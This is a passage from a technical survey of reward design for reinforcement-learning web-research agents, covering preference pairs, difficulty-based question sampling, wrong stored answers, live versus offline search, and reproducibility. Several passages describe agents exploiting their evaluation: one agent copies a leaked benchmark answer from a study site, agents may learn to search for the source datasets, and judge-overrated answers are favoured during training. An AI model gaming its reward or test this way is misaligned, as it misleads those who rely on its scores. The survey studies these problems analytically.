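Here *y*<sup>+</sup> is the chosen answer and *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one, each including the agent's reasoning. π is the model being trained, π<sub>0</sub> its starting version, σ the logistic function and β a constant, set to 0.5. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula does not include the size of the score gap, so a pair with a narrow gap counts as much as one with a wide gap. The minimum gap removes the closest pairs, whose order the judge's random error could easily reverse.

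DPO also uses the bad answers, which a filter would discard. Its pairs are fixed, so the agent cannot keep testing the judge for weaknesses as it could if the judge's score were the reward. But pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of twenty answers still favours answers the judge overrates.

The table gives results on 100 other questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 6.71 | 8.18 |
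| Insight | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| Factuality | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| Searches per answer | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Answers with malformed citations | 6% | 9% |

The tuned agent matched the chosen training answers in average clarity, at 8.13, but its factuality remained well below their 49.3. Yamada and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy click data and missing factuality scores for half the questions. Learning a clearer style from a chosen answer may also be easier than learning how to find the facts for a new question. The training pairs and the test results both relied on the same kind of o3-mini scoring, so some of the improvement in clarity and insight may be specific to that judge. The competition award is more independent evidence of quality, but it applies to the whole system, including its improved search tool.

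The rise in malformed citations is a difference of three answers and could be chance, although versions trained with larger minimum gaps had even higher rates, at 11% and 13%. The filter may explain the rise. The team removed malformed answers before training, so no rejected answer contained a malformed citation, and the pairs could not teach the agent to avoid one.

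## Choosing questions by difficulty

A model can learn from any example that passes the filter during fine-tuning, but with GRPO it learns from a question only when its rollouts on that question earn different rewards. Even a carefully designed reward does little to improve the model if most questions are too easy or too hard for it. Choosing the questions is therefore part of designing the reward. The choice has to change during training, since questions become easier as the model improves.

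### Dynamic sampling and its cost

The usual remedy, dynamic sampling, comes from training on mathematics. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found in *DAPO* that, as training went on, their model solved more and more questions on every attempt. Fewer questions in each batch then contributed to the update, which made it noisier. Dynamic sampling replaces each question whose sixteen rollouts all succeed or all fail, until the batch is full.

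Dynamic sampling raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes to GRPO, but dynamic sampling was added last, and the gains might have differed if the changes had been added in another order. Training with dynamic sampling also reached the same accuracy sooner than training without it, despite the discarded rollouts, because it needed fewer updates.

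How many rollouts does it take to see both a success and a failure? Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, derive the expected number for a question the model solves with probability *p*. If the first rollout succeeds, the first failure takes another 1/(1 − *p*) rollouts on average. If it fails, the first success takes another 1/*p*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding the first rollout gives

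$$E[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

At a 50% success rate this is 1/0.25 − 1, or 3. At 10% or 90% it is 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.

Xu and Ding present this as the number of rollouts that dynamic sampling needs, but the formula assumes that the program keeps retrying the same question. DAPO generates a group of fixed size and moves to another question if the rollouts all succeed or all fail. If all the questions are equally hard, DAPO generates an average of *G* / (1 − *p<sup>G</sup>* − (1 − *p*)*<sup>G</sup>*) rollouts for each group of *G* that it keeps. The table compares the results of the two formulas.

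| Success rate | Rollouts to see both outcomes | Groups of 8 that are unanimous | Rollouts per usable group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1% | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 43% | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 66% | 24 |
| 1% | 100 | 92% | 104 |

Questions with a success rate between 25% and 75% require little sampling, but the amount needed rises steeply outside that range. The extra sampling matters more for search agents than for mathematics, because each rollout may include dozens of paid searches. Xu and Ding point out that papers using dynamic sampling usually count only updates as training steps, although there may be several times as many sampling rounds.

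### Filling a batch without waiting

WebDancer uses DAPO. For an agent that searches the web, topping up a batch is slow because the replacement groups may have to wait until the first ones finish. In WebSailor, Li and colleagues avoid the wait with a variant called duplicating sampling policy optimization, or DUPO:

1. Before training, they remove questions that are too easy, meaning those with eight correct rollouts out of eight.
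2. During training, the agent generates one group of rollouts for each question in the batch.
3. The program removes the groups whose rewards do not vary.
4. It fills the empty places with random copies of the remaining groups.

Li and colleagues say DUPO is about two to three times faster than DAPO's dynamic sampling. This is plausible, because if all rollouts score the same in 60% of groups, DAPO has to generate 2.5 times as many groups as the batch needs, while DUPO generates no replacements.

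However, DUPO processes batches faster but does not necessarily learn faster. Suppose a batch has 128 places and 60% of the groups are unanimous. DAPO gets 128 different useful groups, while DUPO gets about 51, each appearing 2.5 times on average, and the copies contain no new information. The paper does not compare the two methods' accuracy after equal training time, so DUPO's advantage in practice is unknown.

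DUPO's copies mainly keep the update from shrinking when many groups drop out. In Fathom, Singh and colleagues get the same effect without copying. They multiply the advantages in groups with varying rewards by the total number of groups divided by the number of groups with varying rewards. If only 8 of 32 groups have varying rewards, the multiplier is 4. This also avoids DUPO's random weighting, where one question may appear four times in a batch and another only once.

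To improve efficiency, *WebSailor-V2* replaces dynamic sampling with larger batches and groups. For a question with a 10% success rate, the share of unanimous groups falls from 43% with eight rollouts to 19% with sixteen and 3% with thirty-two. But larger groups also add rollouts for questions the agent always or never solves, which are useless at any group size. The preprint gives a batch size of 128 but no group size, so readers cannot work out how many groups were wasted.

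### Replacing questions as the model improves

Tongyi DeepResearch selects questions by difficulty mostly outside the training loop. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, the fine-tuned model first attempts every question in a large collection several times. The team removes the questions the model always solves or always fails, then starts reinforcement learning on the rest. During training, a program checks recent rollouts for questions that have become too easy.

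Meanwhile, a separate process runs intermediate versions of the model on the whole original collection and puts questions that have become moderately difficult in a reserve pool. After a set number of steps, or when the reward stops rising, the program removes the mastered questions and adds new ones from the pool without pausing training.

A question with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so an initial filter that uses eight attempts would wrongly reject many learnable questions. Tongyi's background process can recover them by checking rejected questions again later. This requires a steady stream of rollouts that serve only to measure difficulty, and the report does not give their number.

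Replacing easy questions during training can also keep the average reward level while the model improves. Tongyi's reward rose anyway, so its reward curve probably understates the improvement.

Difficulty also depends on the agent's limits. In Tongyi's context-length experiment, the versions with shorter context limits levelled off at a lower reward because some questions chosen for the longest-context version needed more text than the others could handle. A published question set selected for one model may therefore be a poor fit for another.

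At the end of each pass through Fathom's training data, Singh and colleagues drop any question with a solve rate of at least 90%, and the paper describes no way for a dropped question to return. They use only five rollouts per question, so the agent has to solve a question five times out of five for it to be dropped. This can happen by luck, since a question whose true success rate stayed at 60% would have a 55% chance of at least one perfect score in the ten passes of the first training stage.

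The printed rule counts a rollout as solved if its reward is above zero, but a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1. Taken literally, the rule would drop a question after five such answers, removing the hardest questions along with the easiest. The actual code may use a higher threshold, as Fathom's replay rule does.

That replay rule is for questions the agent used to solve. For each question, the program stores the latest rollout with a reward above 0.5. If all five new rollouts fail, it replaces one of them at random with the stored success. With a right-or-wrong reward, the stored success gets an advantage of +2 and each of the four remaining failures gets −0.5. Without replay, all five advantages would be zero. Replay cannot help with a question the agent has never solved, and Singh and colleagues blame replay for the stalled search length described earlier.

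Pruning, rescaling and replay together raised Fathom's average score on four benchmarks from 47.8 under plain GRPO to 51.0. Singh and colleagues did not test them separately.

| Recipe | Selection before training | Selection during training | Rollouts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | No difficulty filter described | Replaces unanimous groups with new questions | 16 |
| WebSailor | Drops questions solved 8 times out of 8 | Replaces unanimous groups with copies of others | 8 |
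| WebSailor-V2 | Automated, rule not given | Keeps unanimous groups, adjusts the question set | Not given |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Drops questions always solved or always failed | Swaps mastered questions for newly solvable ones | Not given |
| Fathom | Keeps questions that need a search | Drops solved questions, replays old successes | 5 |

WebSailor's group size comes from *ORBIT* (2026), a project on generating training questions cheaply, which notes that WebSailor provided few other training details.

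Another approach is to predict a question's difficulty before spending any rollouts on it. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate *v* of the model's success rate on each question and draw questions with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{v(1-v)}+0.05$$

A question the model solves half the time gets a sampling weight of 0.55 and one it never solves gets 0.05, so the first is sampled eleven times as often. The constant 0.05 keeps every question in the sampling pool in case its difficulty changes. The model makes one attempt each time a question is sampled, and the running estimate of its success rate on that question replaces the group mean as the baseline. A rare success on a hard question therefore produces a large advantage even without a failed attempt to compare it with.

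They tested this on mathematics with a Python tool. Under GRPO, the share of rollouts in unanimous groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Their method raised majority-vote accuracy over 32 answers from 60.4% to 63.8%, but average single-answer accuracy only from 55.7% to 56.0%. The GRPO run had no dynamic sampling, so the experiment does not show whether predicting difficulty works better than filtering for it. The idea may be more useful for search agents than for mathematics, since search rollouts use more resources and vary more in length.

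### When the stored answer is wrong

Another reason Wu and colleagues give for using dynamic sampling in WebDancer is that it removes faulty synthetic questions. This works when the stored answer is so wrong that no rollout matches it, because the program drops questions that every rollout fails.

A wrong reference answer does more harm when it is plausible. For example, a program might write a question about the year a museum opened, using a page that gives 1912 when the true year is 1921. In a group of eight rollouts, six answer 1921, one answers 1930, and one finds the incorrect page and answers 1912. The judge marks only the 1912 answer correct. Because the rewards vary, the filter keeps the question, and GRPO gives the 1912 rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the six correct rollouts −0.38.

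Rewards alone may not distinguish a faulty question, one whose stored answer is wrong, from a sound but difficult question that the filter is meant to keep. Filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions are faulty. If the filter removes 70% of the sound questions because all attempts at each one receive the same reward, but only half of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises from 5% to about 8%.

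The methods that track progress can make this problem worse. Tongyi's refreshing and Fathom's pruning remove a sound question once the agent has mastered it, but they can keep a faulty one until the agent has learned the wrong answer. Fathom's replay could also store the rollout that answered 1912 and bring it back whenever five new rollouts answer 1921. Larger groups also make an accidental match more likely. If 2% of rollouts match a wrong stored answer, a group of eight has a 15% chance of containing a match, and a group of thirty-two has a 48% chance.

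There is little evidence on how often this happens. Li and colleagues do not say how many of WebSailor's questions have more than one valid answer. They claim that the stored answer is always one of the valid ones, but one of the two examples they print casts doubt on this. That question asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, with a melody by a musician trained in western Colombia. The stored answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks wrong unless the mistake was made in preparing the paper.

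Their accuracy figures for two strong models with browsing tools give a rough sense of scale.

| Questions | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| WebDancer's training set | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| WebSailor's, before filtering | 47.3% | 38.9% |
| BrowseComp | 26.3% | 9.5% |

If o4-mini matches the stored answer on 90.2% of WebDancer's questions, then at most about 10% of the stored answers are wrong, not counting any where o4-mini repeated the generator's mistake. For WebSailor the same ceiling is 53%, which is too high to be informative, because o4-mini fails some of those questions because they are hard rather than because the stored answer is wrong.

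Checking such questions by hand is difficult. Li and colleagues report that human researchers could not solve them within about two hours. To teach the agent to cross-check, WebSailor-V2's generator also inserts plausible false details, such as the publication year of a related paper by the same author, so a contradiction in one of these questions may be deliberate.

Fathom has the most explicit safeguard among these recipes. Singh and colleagues keep a question only if o3 and o4-mini, both using web search, reach the same correct answer and GPT-4o without search does not. This should remove many bad questions, but o3 and o4-mini also wrote the questions and both come from OpenAI, so they could share a mistake or rely on the same bad page.

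Wan and colleagues also filtered out low-quality training samples, but their overall improvement does not isolate the effect of the filter.

The training rollouts can also help find wrong stored answers with little extra work. In the museum example, six of eight rollouts answer 1921, while the stored answer is 1912. A recipe could set aside any question where most rollouts agree on an answer that the judge rejects, and have a stronger model check the sources. Deleting these questions automatically would be a mistake, because some would be sound questions that the agent consistently gets wrong.

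### Training on BrowseComp itself

The WebSailor-V2 team reports that training on the BrowseComp test questions gave much worse results than training on synthetic ones. This suggests that difficulty isn't all that matters, since a benchmark's own questions presumably have the right difficulty for it. The team gives no scores and doesn't specify which tests it used for the comparison. If BrowseComp was among them, the result is surprising, because the model would have been tested on questions it had trained on.

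*WebSailor-V2* hypothesizes that synthetic questions follow a consistent pattern the model can learn, while BrowseComp's questions are too noisy and too few to reveal one. BrowseComp is indeed much smaller, with about 1,270 questions compared with over 30,000 in the synthetic set, though the team also used the synthetic set for fine-tuning. If each batch held 128 questions, the model would get through all of BrowseComp in ten steps and then start repeating it.

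Difficulty is another possible explanation. After its cold start, WebSailor-V2 solved 24.4% of BrowseComp questions, while its reward during training on synthetic questions ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. BrowseComp's creators had removed easy questions, so many of the remaining ones would probably have produced groups in which every attempt failed. WebSailor-V2 does not replace such groups, so the model may have learned nothing about finding answers from much of each batch. A further experiment could separate the effect of difficulty from that of consistency by comparing training on only the BrowseComp questions that the model sometimes solves with training on the same number of synthetic questions with similar success rates.

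## Live web, fixed corpora and simulators

A question's difficulty also depends on where the agent searches. If the answer appears only in a 2008 press release, an agent on the live web may find it, but one limited to a copy of Wikipedia can't. The reward therefore depends on both the agent and its environment. An agent may score zero because it searched badly, because the evidence was missing or because a tool failed.

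Search-R1 trains on a fixed corpus, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. WebDancer, Fathom and DR Tulu search the live web. WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch tune their methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia, then train the final model on the live web.

### A fixed corpus has to contain the evidence

Wikipedia is enough for Search-R1 because it contains the answers to most of the training questions. For harder questions, *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a corpus of 15 million web documents, plus 10,000 "gold" documents containing the evidence for its roughly 6,000 training questions. The researchers found the gold documents by searching the live web once for each question together with its answer. A large open model then researched the questions offline, without the answers. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model on the large model's successful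 attempts, without reinforcement learning.

The team also repeated the process without the gold documents. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with its own fixed document collection.

| Corpus | Attempts that reached a gold document | Teacher's accuracy | Trained model on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gold documents | 29.5% | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Without | 1.7% | 43.8% | 6.4% |

The teacher still answered 43.8% of questions correctly without the gold documents. Some of those answers may have come from other pages with the same facts, but many probably came from memory. A student that imitates such attempts learns to answer without finding evidence, which would explain why its score fell so much further than the teacher's. The two students may also have had different amounts of training data. The one that scored 54.8% may be the main model, which has the same score and was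 trained on up to sixteen attempts per question, while this experiment generated four.

Reinforcement learning would have the same problem. If the corpus lacks the evidence for a question, an agent can get the correctness reward only by remembering or guessing the answer, and GRPO then reinforces the rollouts that remembered or guessed correctly.

With a well-stocked corpus, researchers can tell why a rollout failed. On BrowseComp-Plus, Li and colleagues found that the teacher was right 86.7% of the time when it opened a gold document and 7.9% of the time when it never did. On the live web, nobody has a full list of the pages that hold the evidence, so an agent that never found the right page and one that misread it both score zero, and researchers can't tell the two failures apart.

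Offline search also costs less. The team estimates that its 5.76 million search requests would have cost between $5,760 and $28,800 through commercial services. It puts the offline cost at zero, but this excludes the hardware that runs the search engine. Failed attempts averaged 48.8 searches and successful ones 22.1, so about 63% of a commercial search bill would have paid for failed attempts.

### What carries over to the live web

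The OpenResearcher model trained only offline, but it also improved on live-web tests. The table compares it with Nvidia's standard Nemotron model and with Tongyi DeepResearch, whose live-web scores come from the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*.

| Benchmark | Search | Nemotron | OpenResearcher | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Fixed corpus | 20.8 | 54.8 | 44.5 |
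| BrowseComp | Live web | 10.6 | 26.3 | 43.4 |
| GAIA | Live web | 50.5 | 64.1 | 70.9 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Live web | 55.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Skills learned offline clearly transfer to the live web, but the two agents rank differently in the two settings. OpenResearcher leads Tongyi DeepResearch by 10 points on the fixed corpus of BrowseComp-Plus and trails it by 17 on live BrowseComp. Tongyi's longer training could explain why it leads on the live web, but not why it trails offline. Each agent probably benefited from being tested in conditions similar to its training. The BrowseComp-Plus test retrieved documents with the same embedding model as OpenResearcher's training corpus, and Tongyi DeepResearch finished its training on the live web.

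Smaller changes of environment matter less. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu with Crawl4AI, a free page reader, and ran their main tests with Jina, a commercial one. The agent averaged 66.0 when tested with Crawl4AI and 65.5 with Jina. *DEEPRUBRIC* used a local document collection throughout training, and its agent still matched DR Tulu on three report benchmarks.

### The same query, different results

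Live search results vary even when the agent sends the same query. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice, either almost simultaneously or a week apart, and counted how many results the two lists shared.

| Results shared | Repeated at once | Repeated after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.34 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 6.01 |
| Top 10, at the same rank | 5.64 | 2.93 |

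When a search was repeated after a week, four of the ten results differed on average. More than two differed even when it was repeated immediately, so over half of the variation comes from the search service rather than changes to the web.

This variation adds noise to the reward. Suppose eight rollouts send the same good query, but the search service omits the decisive page from one rollout's results. If that rollout fails and the others succeed, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, although the agent behaved identically in all eight. Such accidents should largely average out over many questions, but they slow learning. DR Tulu's tool library reduces this noise by caching results, so rollouts that send identical queries get the same list. A rollout that words its query differently still depends on a fresh call.

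Failed calls can also bias the reward. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of failing, and one failure ruins the rollout. A rollout with 5 calls then succeeds 95% of the time, and one with 50 calls only 61% of the time, so the reward favours short searches regardless of what the question requires. If the system retries each failed call once, and failures are independent, the 50-call rollout succeeds 99.5% of the time. A retry rule can therefore affect search length as much as an explicit term for search in the reward formula.

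### When DR Tulu's search credits ran out

The DR Tulu team ran out of credits several times during training with Serper, the company that supplied its Google results. Each time, every web search returned an error until someone refilled the account. Reward and output length fell, while the number of tool calls rose because the agent retried the failed searches.

The agent's average on the four report benchmarks still rose from 59.6 at step 1,000, just before one of these outages, to 63.7 at step 1,900. Shao and colleagues conclude that the training is "somewhat robust" to tool errors. They do not say how long the outage lasted, and no parallel run had working search throughout, so the agent may have learned nothing useful during the outage and improved only afterwards.

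GRPO's baseline may partly explain why the damage was limited. An outage that affects all eight reports on a question lowers all their scores, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shared loss. The judge can still tell the better reports from the worse ones. In addition, DR Tulu's paper search came from another provider, so the agent could still research scientific questions. A service that fails for only some of the rollouts in a group should do more harm, because subtracting the mean doesn't remove the difference between them.

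The outage could still have taught bad habits, because DR Tulu's search term gives full marks even for searches that return only errors.

### Wikipedia first, then the live web

Alibaba's two teams tried to keep such failures out of training. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* explains that unreliable tools make it nearly impossible to tell whether a poor result comes from the agent or its environment. Both teams put a layer between the agent and the web that limits the rate of requests, caches results, retries calls that time out and switches to a backup when a provider fails. Switching providers prevents a failed call, but the backup may return different pages.

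Before the live run, both teams tested their methods in a simulator made up of an offline Wikipedia and local versions of the search tools. They also ran their question generators on this Wikipedia, so the simulator's questions have answers in its corpus. Experiments in the simulator are fast and cheap, and no outside service limits the number of searches. *WebSailor-V2* describes adjusting training settings and checking reward designs in the simulator, then using the chosen configuration for the live run.

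The case for the simulator depends on whether its results predict those on the live web. *WebSailor-V2* reports a "high correlation" between reward and accuracy trends in the two environments, but gives no number and shows no curve from the simulator. The Tongyi team plots a simulator curve and describes it as closely matching the live one, also without a number. Two rising curves are weak evidence, because reward rises in most successful training runs and the two environments used different questions. A stronger test would try several reward designs in both environments and check whether they rank in the same order.

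WebSailor-V2 also presents the rising reward in its live run as evidence that the two-stage arrangement prevents destructive updates. The paper includes no live run with settings chosen another way, so the management layer, the data or the algorithm could equally explain the stability.

Entropy, or variety in the model's choices, stayed high throughout the live run. The team suspects that this was because web results do not follow a fixed distribution, but that explanation is also open to doubt because the paper describes the management layer as giving the agent a deterministic and stable interface. The layer can make a repeated call return the same result, but it can't make the web as a whole predictable. The team could have tested its explanation in the simulator, where entropy should fall if the changing web keeps it high.

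Neither team treats the simulator as a replacement for the web. *WebSailor-V2* compares it to a wind tunnel, and the Tongyi team acknowledges a notable gap between simulated and real search. Such a simulator seems well suited to testing whether a penalty prevents format collapse, since the result depends little on page content. It is less useful for judging how far the agent should search, because the live web has far more places to look.

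### Answers that go out of date

Live search creates another problem when the answer to a question changes. Suppose a program writes a question in March about who directs a museum, and the director leaves in June. An agent that reads the museum's current website then gets no reward, while one that relies on an old article gets full reward. Training on such questions teaches the agent to prefer outdated sources.

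Teams can reduce the problem by using questions about settled facts. One of Tongyi's printed questions is about which American regiment took part in an organizational swap in the 1930s, and its answer will not change. But an agent trained only on such questions gets little practice in checking whether a page is current.

Criteria for grading reports can also become outdated during training. DR Tulu's full run lasted 70 days, so this could have happened to some of the criteria written before it began. Criteria added during training can reflect some newer events.

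On a fixed corpus, the stored answer and the documents can come from the same period, but the model's training data may be newer. Search-R1 uses a base model from 2024 and a Wikipedia snapshot from 2018. If a record was broken between those dates, the reward favours an answer that names the old holder. This may do little harm, since it trains the agent to rely on retrieved documents rather than its memory.

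### Pages that publish the answers

The live web also contains benchmark questions with their answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents find them. In one example, Tongyi DeepResearch reached a Chegg study-site page that contained the answer to its medical question, dropped its own reasoning and gave that answer.

The team ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical or scientific questions and had a language model check whether the retrieved text revealed the answer. The last column below is calculated from the team's counts for each group of questions.

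| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, leaked ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, the figure for Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the gap between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 for which no search returned a benchmark-related link. The agent found leaked answers to only three questions, which can account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest may be because the 77 questions were harder. However, the detector caught only 83.3% of the leaks that human checkers found on Medbullets,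 so the true number of leaks is probably somewhat higher than three.

Finding links to benchmark material matters much less than finding the answers. On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy was 90.2% when its searches returned no such links, and 84.4% when they returned links but the agent found neither the question's text nor its answer. An earlier study by Han and colleagues looked for links to Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, but counting links can misjudge how much an agent benefits.

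Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much to its score. Restricting an agent to curated sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu's agent, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

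These are all test results, and the effect on training could be larger. If one rollout finds a published answer to a hard question and the others fail, GRPO strongly reinforces that rollout. The agent may then learn to paste whole questions into the search engine or look for the dataset they came from. Newly generated questions avoid this problem until their authors release them. After that, anyone who trains on them with live search faces it. C-GRPO's evidence check offers some protection, because a page that gives only the question and its final answer does not name the intermediate entities.

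Blocking known pages is the obvious defence. In one evaluation, Shao and colleagues used questions about gene variants that they had adapted from a published paper, and removed every search result that pointed to the paper or its supplementary files. They could not do the same for the closed commercial agents, though none of those cited the paper. The descriptions of Alibaba's management layers mention caching, retries and backup providers, but no block list for training.

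A team using a fixed corpus can more easily exclude pages that contain its questions, because it can search the whole collection for them before training. Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents on a closed collection, where they all search the same documents.

### What a fixed corpus leaves out

Search-R1's environment lacks some tools that don't require the live web, such as a way to open pages. Li and colleagues measured the value of such tools offline by giving their teacher model different sets of them on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 43.9% with search alone, 56.4% when it could also open documents and 62.2% when it could also search within them for exact words.

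Other skills depend on how the search engine works. In a BrowseComp example from *WebSailor-V2*, the agent had to identify a company from clues about its customers, a lawsuit and a change of leadership. Broad searches turned up McDonald's and FedEx. The agent then searched for several exact phrases at once, including "will become", "Chairman" and "third quarter", and found press releases from FormFactor, whose founder had changed roles in 2008. OpenResearcher's search engine compares the overall meaning of a query with that of each document, so an agent trained with it would have little reason to learn exact-phrase searching. Adding a keyword index would help, provided the corpus included the press releases.

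A single corpus also gives an agent no practice in choosing between sources. DR Tulu, which can search the web, open pages or search scientific papers, used paper search for 90% of its tool calls on the scientific questions of ScholarQA-CS2. Web search and page visits made up about 55% of its calls on the more varied DeepResearch Bench.

A team could add unreliable tools, contradictory pages and several search engines to an offline environment, and could release documents by date so that some answers change during training. But a corpus contains only what its builders collected, so an agent trained on it gets no practice with the kinds of pages they left out.

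## What the projects disclose and what others can reproduce

With a fixed corpus, two groups can search the same documents, but repeating a training run also takes the same reward. To rebuild a reward, a reader needs:

- the formula, with the weight of every term
- the judge model, down to its dated version, and its prompt
- the rules for timeouts, unfinished rollouts and malformed output
- the training questions, with their answers or criteria
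- the training code, which can answer questions the paper leaves open
- a record of failed runs, which explains why the reward took its final form

The table compares the main projects against this list. The release column is based on a comparison in the DR Tulu paper, and a dash means that comparison did not include the project.

| Project | Missing from the formula | What decides the main score | Unfinished or malformed output | Training code and data | Reported trouble |
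|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Nothing | Exact match | Zero, like a wrong answer | Both released | Collapse with GRPO |
| WebDancer | Nothing | Qwen judge, 72 billion parameters | Loses the 0.1 for format | – | Looping outputs after fine-tuning |
| Kimi-Researcher | Discount rate | Final outcome | Some invalid rollouts removed | – | No failed run published |
| SFR-DeepResearch | Weights for reports | Language-model judge | Removed | Neither | Runaway tool calls |
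| Fathom | Nothing | Correctness, plus GPT-4.1's labels for each call | Loses the 0.1 for format | – | Runaway length, then a stall |
| WebSailor-V2 | Size of the negative reward | Method not stated | Overlong excluded, malformed penalized | – | Format collapse, no curves |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Nothing | Method not stated | Overlong excluded | Neither | Policy collapse, no curves |
| DR Tulu | Weights between the terms | GPT-4.1-mini, dated version | Lower format score | Both released | Copying, search outages, citation decline |

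### Who released code and data

Shao and colleagues list whether training code, evaluation code, training data and model weights are available for seven trained agents. Search-R1, DR Tulu and ASearcher (a search agent from Ant Group and Tsinghua University) have all four. Tongyi DeepResearch, WebThinker (from Renmin University) and WebExplorer (from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the company MiniMax) have only evaluation code and weights. SFR-DeepResearch has none of the four.

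One of the compared teams made this list and chose its columns, and DR Tulu is the only system with a tick in every one. Some columns show what each project released, and the rest cover long reports, multiple search tools and citations. The release columns are still useful because anyone can check them, but they don't cover judge versions or failed runs.

The Tongyi team says it open-sources its "complete solutions". The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* lists tool code, prompts and scripts for reproducing its test scores, which let others run the agent but not train it. In April 2026, the project's code repository, Alibaba-NLP's *DeepResearch*, had top-level folders for the agent, evaluation, inference and Alibaba's earlier web agents. None was named for training, though training code could sit in a subfolder.

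The Tongyi report names the judge model for each test, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for BrowseComp, but does not name one for training. Outsiders can therefore regrade the agent's test answers but cannot be sure of recomputing its training reward. Reinforcement learning alone also would not reproduce the released model, because the team made it by averaging the weights of several variants. The report gives the averaging formula but does not identify the variants or give each one's share.

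DR Tulu's release is much more complete, but it has a few gaps. rl-research links to the training questions and the training script, and offers the models from steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000. Some intermediate checkpoints no longer exist. Shao and colleagues' repository has code for the agent, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December 2025, their collection of released files listed about 13,100 fine-tuning examples, whereas the paper describes about 16,000. Neither source explains the difference.

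### Missing numbers

*WebSailor-V2* reports testing "reward shaping" in its simulator and assigning negative rewards for format errors and invalid tool calls. It lists a batch size and a learning rate but no value for the negative reward.

The paper's description fits a malformed-rollout penalty *c* of either 0.1 or 1, but the choice changes how strongly training penalizes malformed rollouts relative to wrong ones. Suppose a group has two correct rollouts, one wrong and one malformed, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −*c*. If *c* is 0.1, the wrong rollout gets an advantage of −0.475 and the malformed one gets −0.575, which is 1.2 times as large. If *c* is 1, they get −0.25 and −1.25, a ratio of five.

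For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues print the rubric judge's prompt and the formulas for the citation, search and format terms, and refer readers to the code for the other prompts and implementation details. Neither the formulas nor the table of training settings includes the weights that combine these terms with the rubric score. *DEEPRUBRIC* prints all four of its reward weights.

The DR Tulu paper is also inconsistent about which model wrote the starting criteria, naming GPT-4.1 in the main text and GPT-4.1-mini in a data appendix. The discrepancy does little harm because the released questions come with their criteria. The criteria added during training are harder to recover because they depend on the reports the agent happened to write, so a second run would produce a different set even with identical code.

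### When the judge belongs to someone else

DR Tulu's judge was the version of GPT-4.1-mini dated April 14, 2025. The date identifies the exact model, but OpenAI decides how long it stays available. The paper identifies the model that wrote new criteria only as GPT-4.1, without a date. Fathom also depends on OpenAI, because GPT-4.1 labels every tool call.

If a company withdraws a judge, nobody can recompute the original reward, even for a saved report. A judge with downloadable weights, like WebDancer's, avoids this problem as long as someone keeps a copy, and exact match avoids it entirely.

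A recipe can still work when its original judge is no longer available. DR Tulu performed only slightly worse when a small open model replaced both GPT models. But a new judge may be stricter or more lenient, so its training curve cannot be compared directly with the old one. Projects could publish a few thousand reports with the original judge's marks so that others can measure how closely a replacement agrees.

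### What other groups have rebuilt

The closest thing to an outside rebuild of DR Tulu comes from the freelancing company Upwork. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, wanted to test a way of giving separate credit for different skills within a rollout. One of their four test environments follows DR Tulu's setup. It uses DR Tulu's released questions, with others from the dataset that had also supplied some of DR Tulu's own, and this reward:

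$$r = 0.7\,r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{cit}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{search}}$$

The formulas for the three small terms are nearly the same as DR Tulu's. Much else is different:

| | DR Tulu | Upwork's version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
| Cold start | About 16,000 examples | None described |
| Criteria | Some added during training | Fixed |
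| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-nano |
| Marks per criterion | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0 to 5 |
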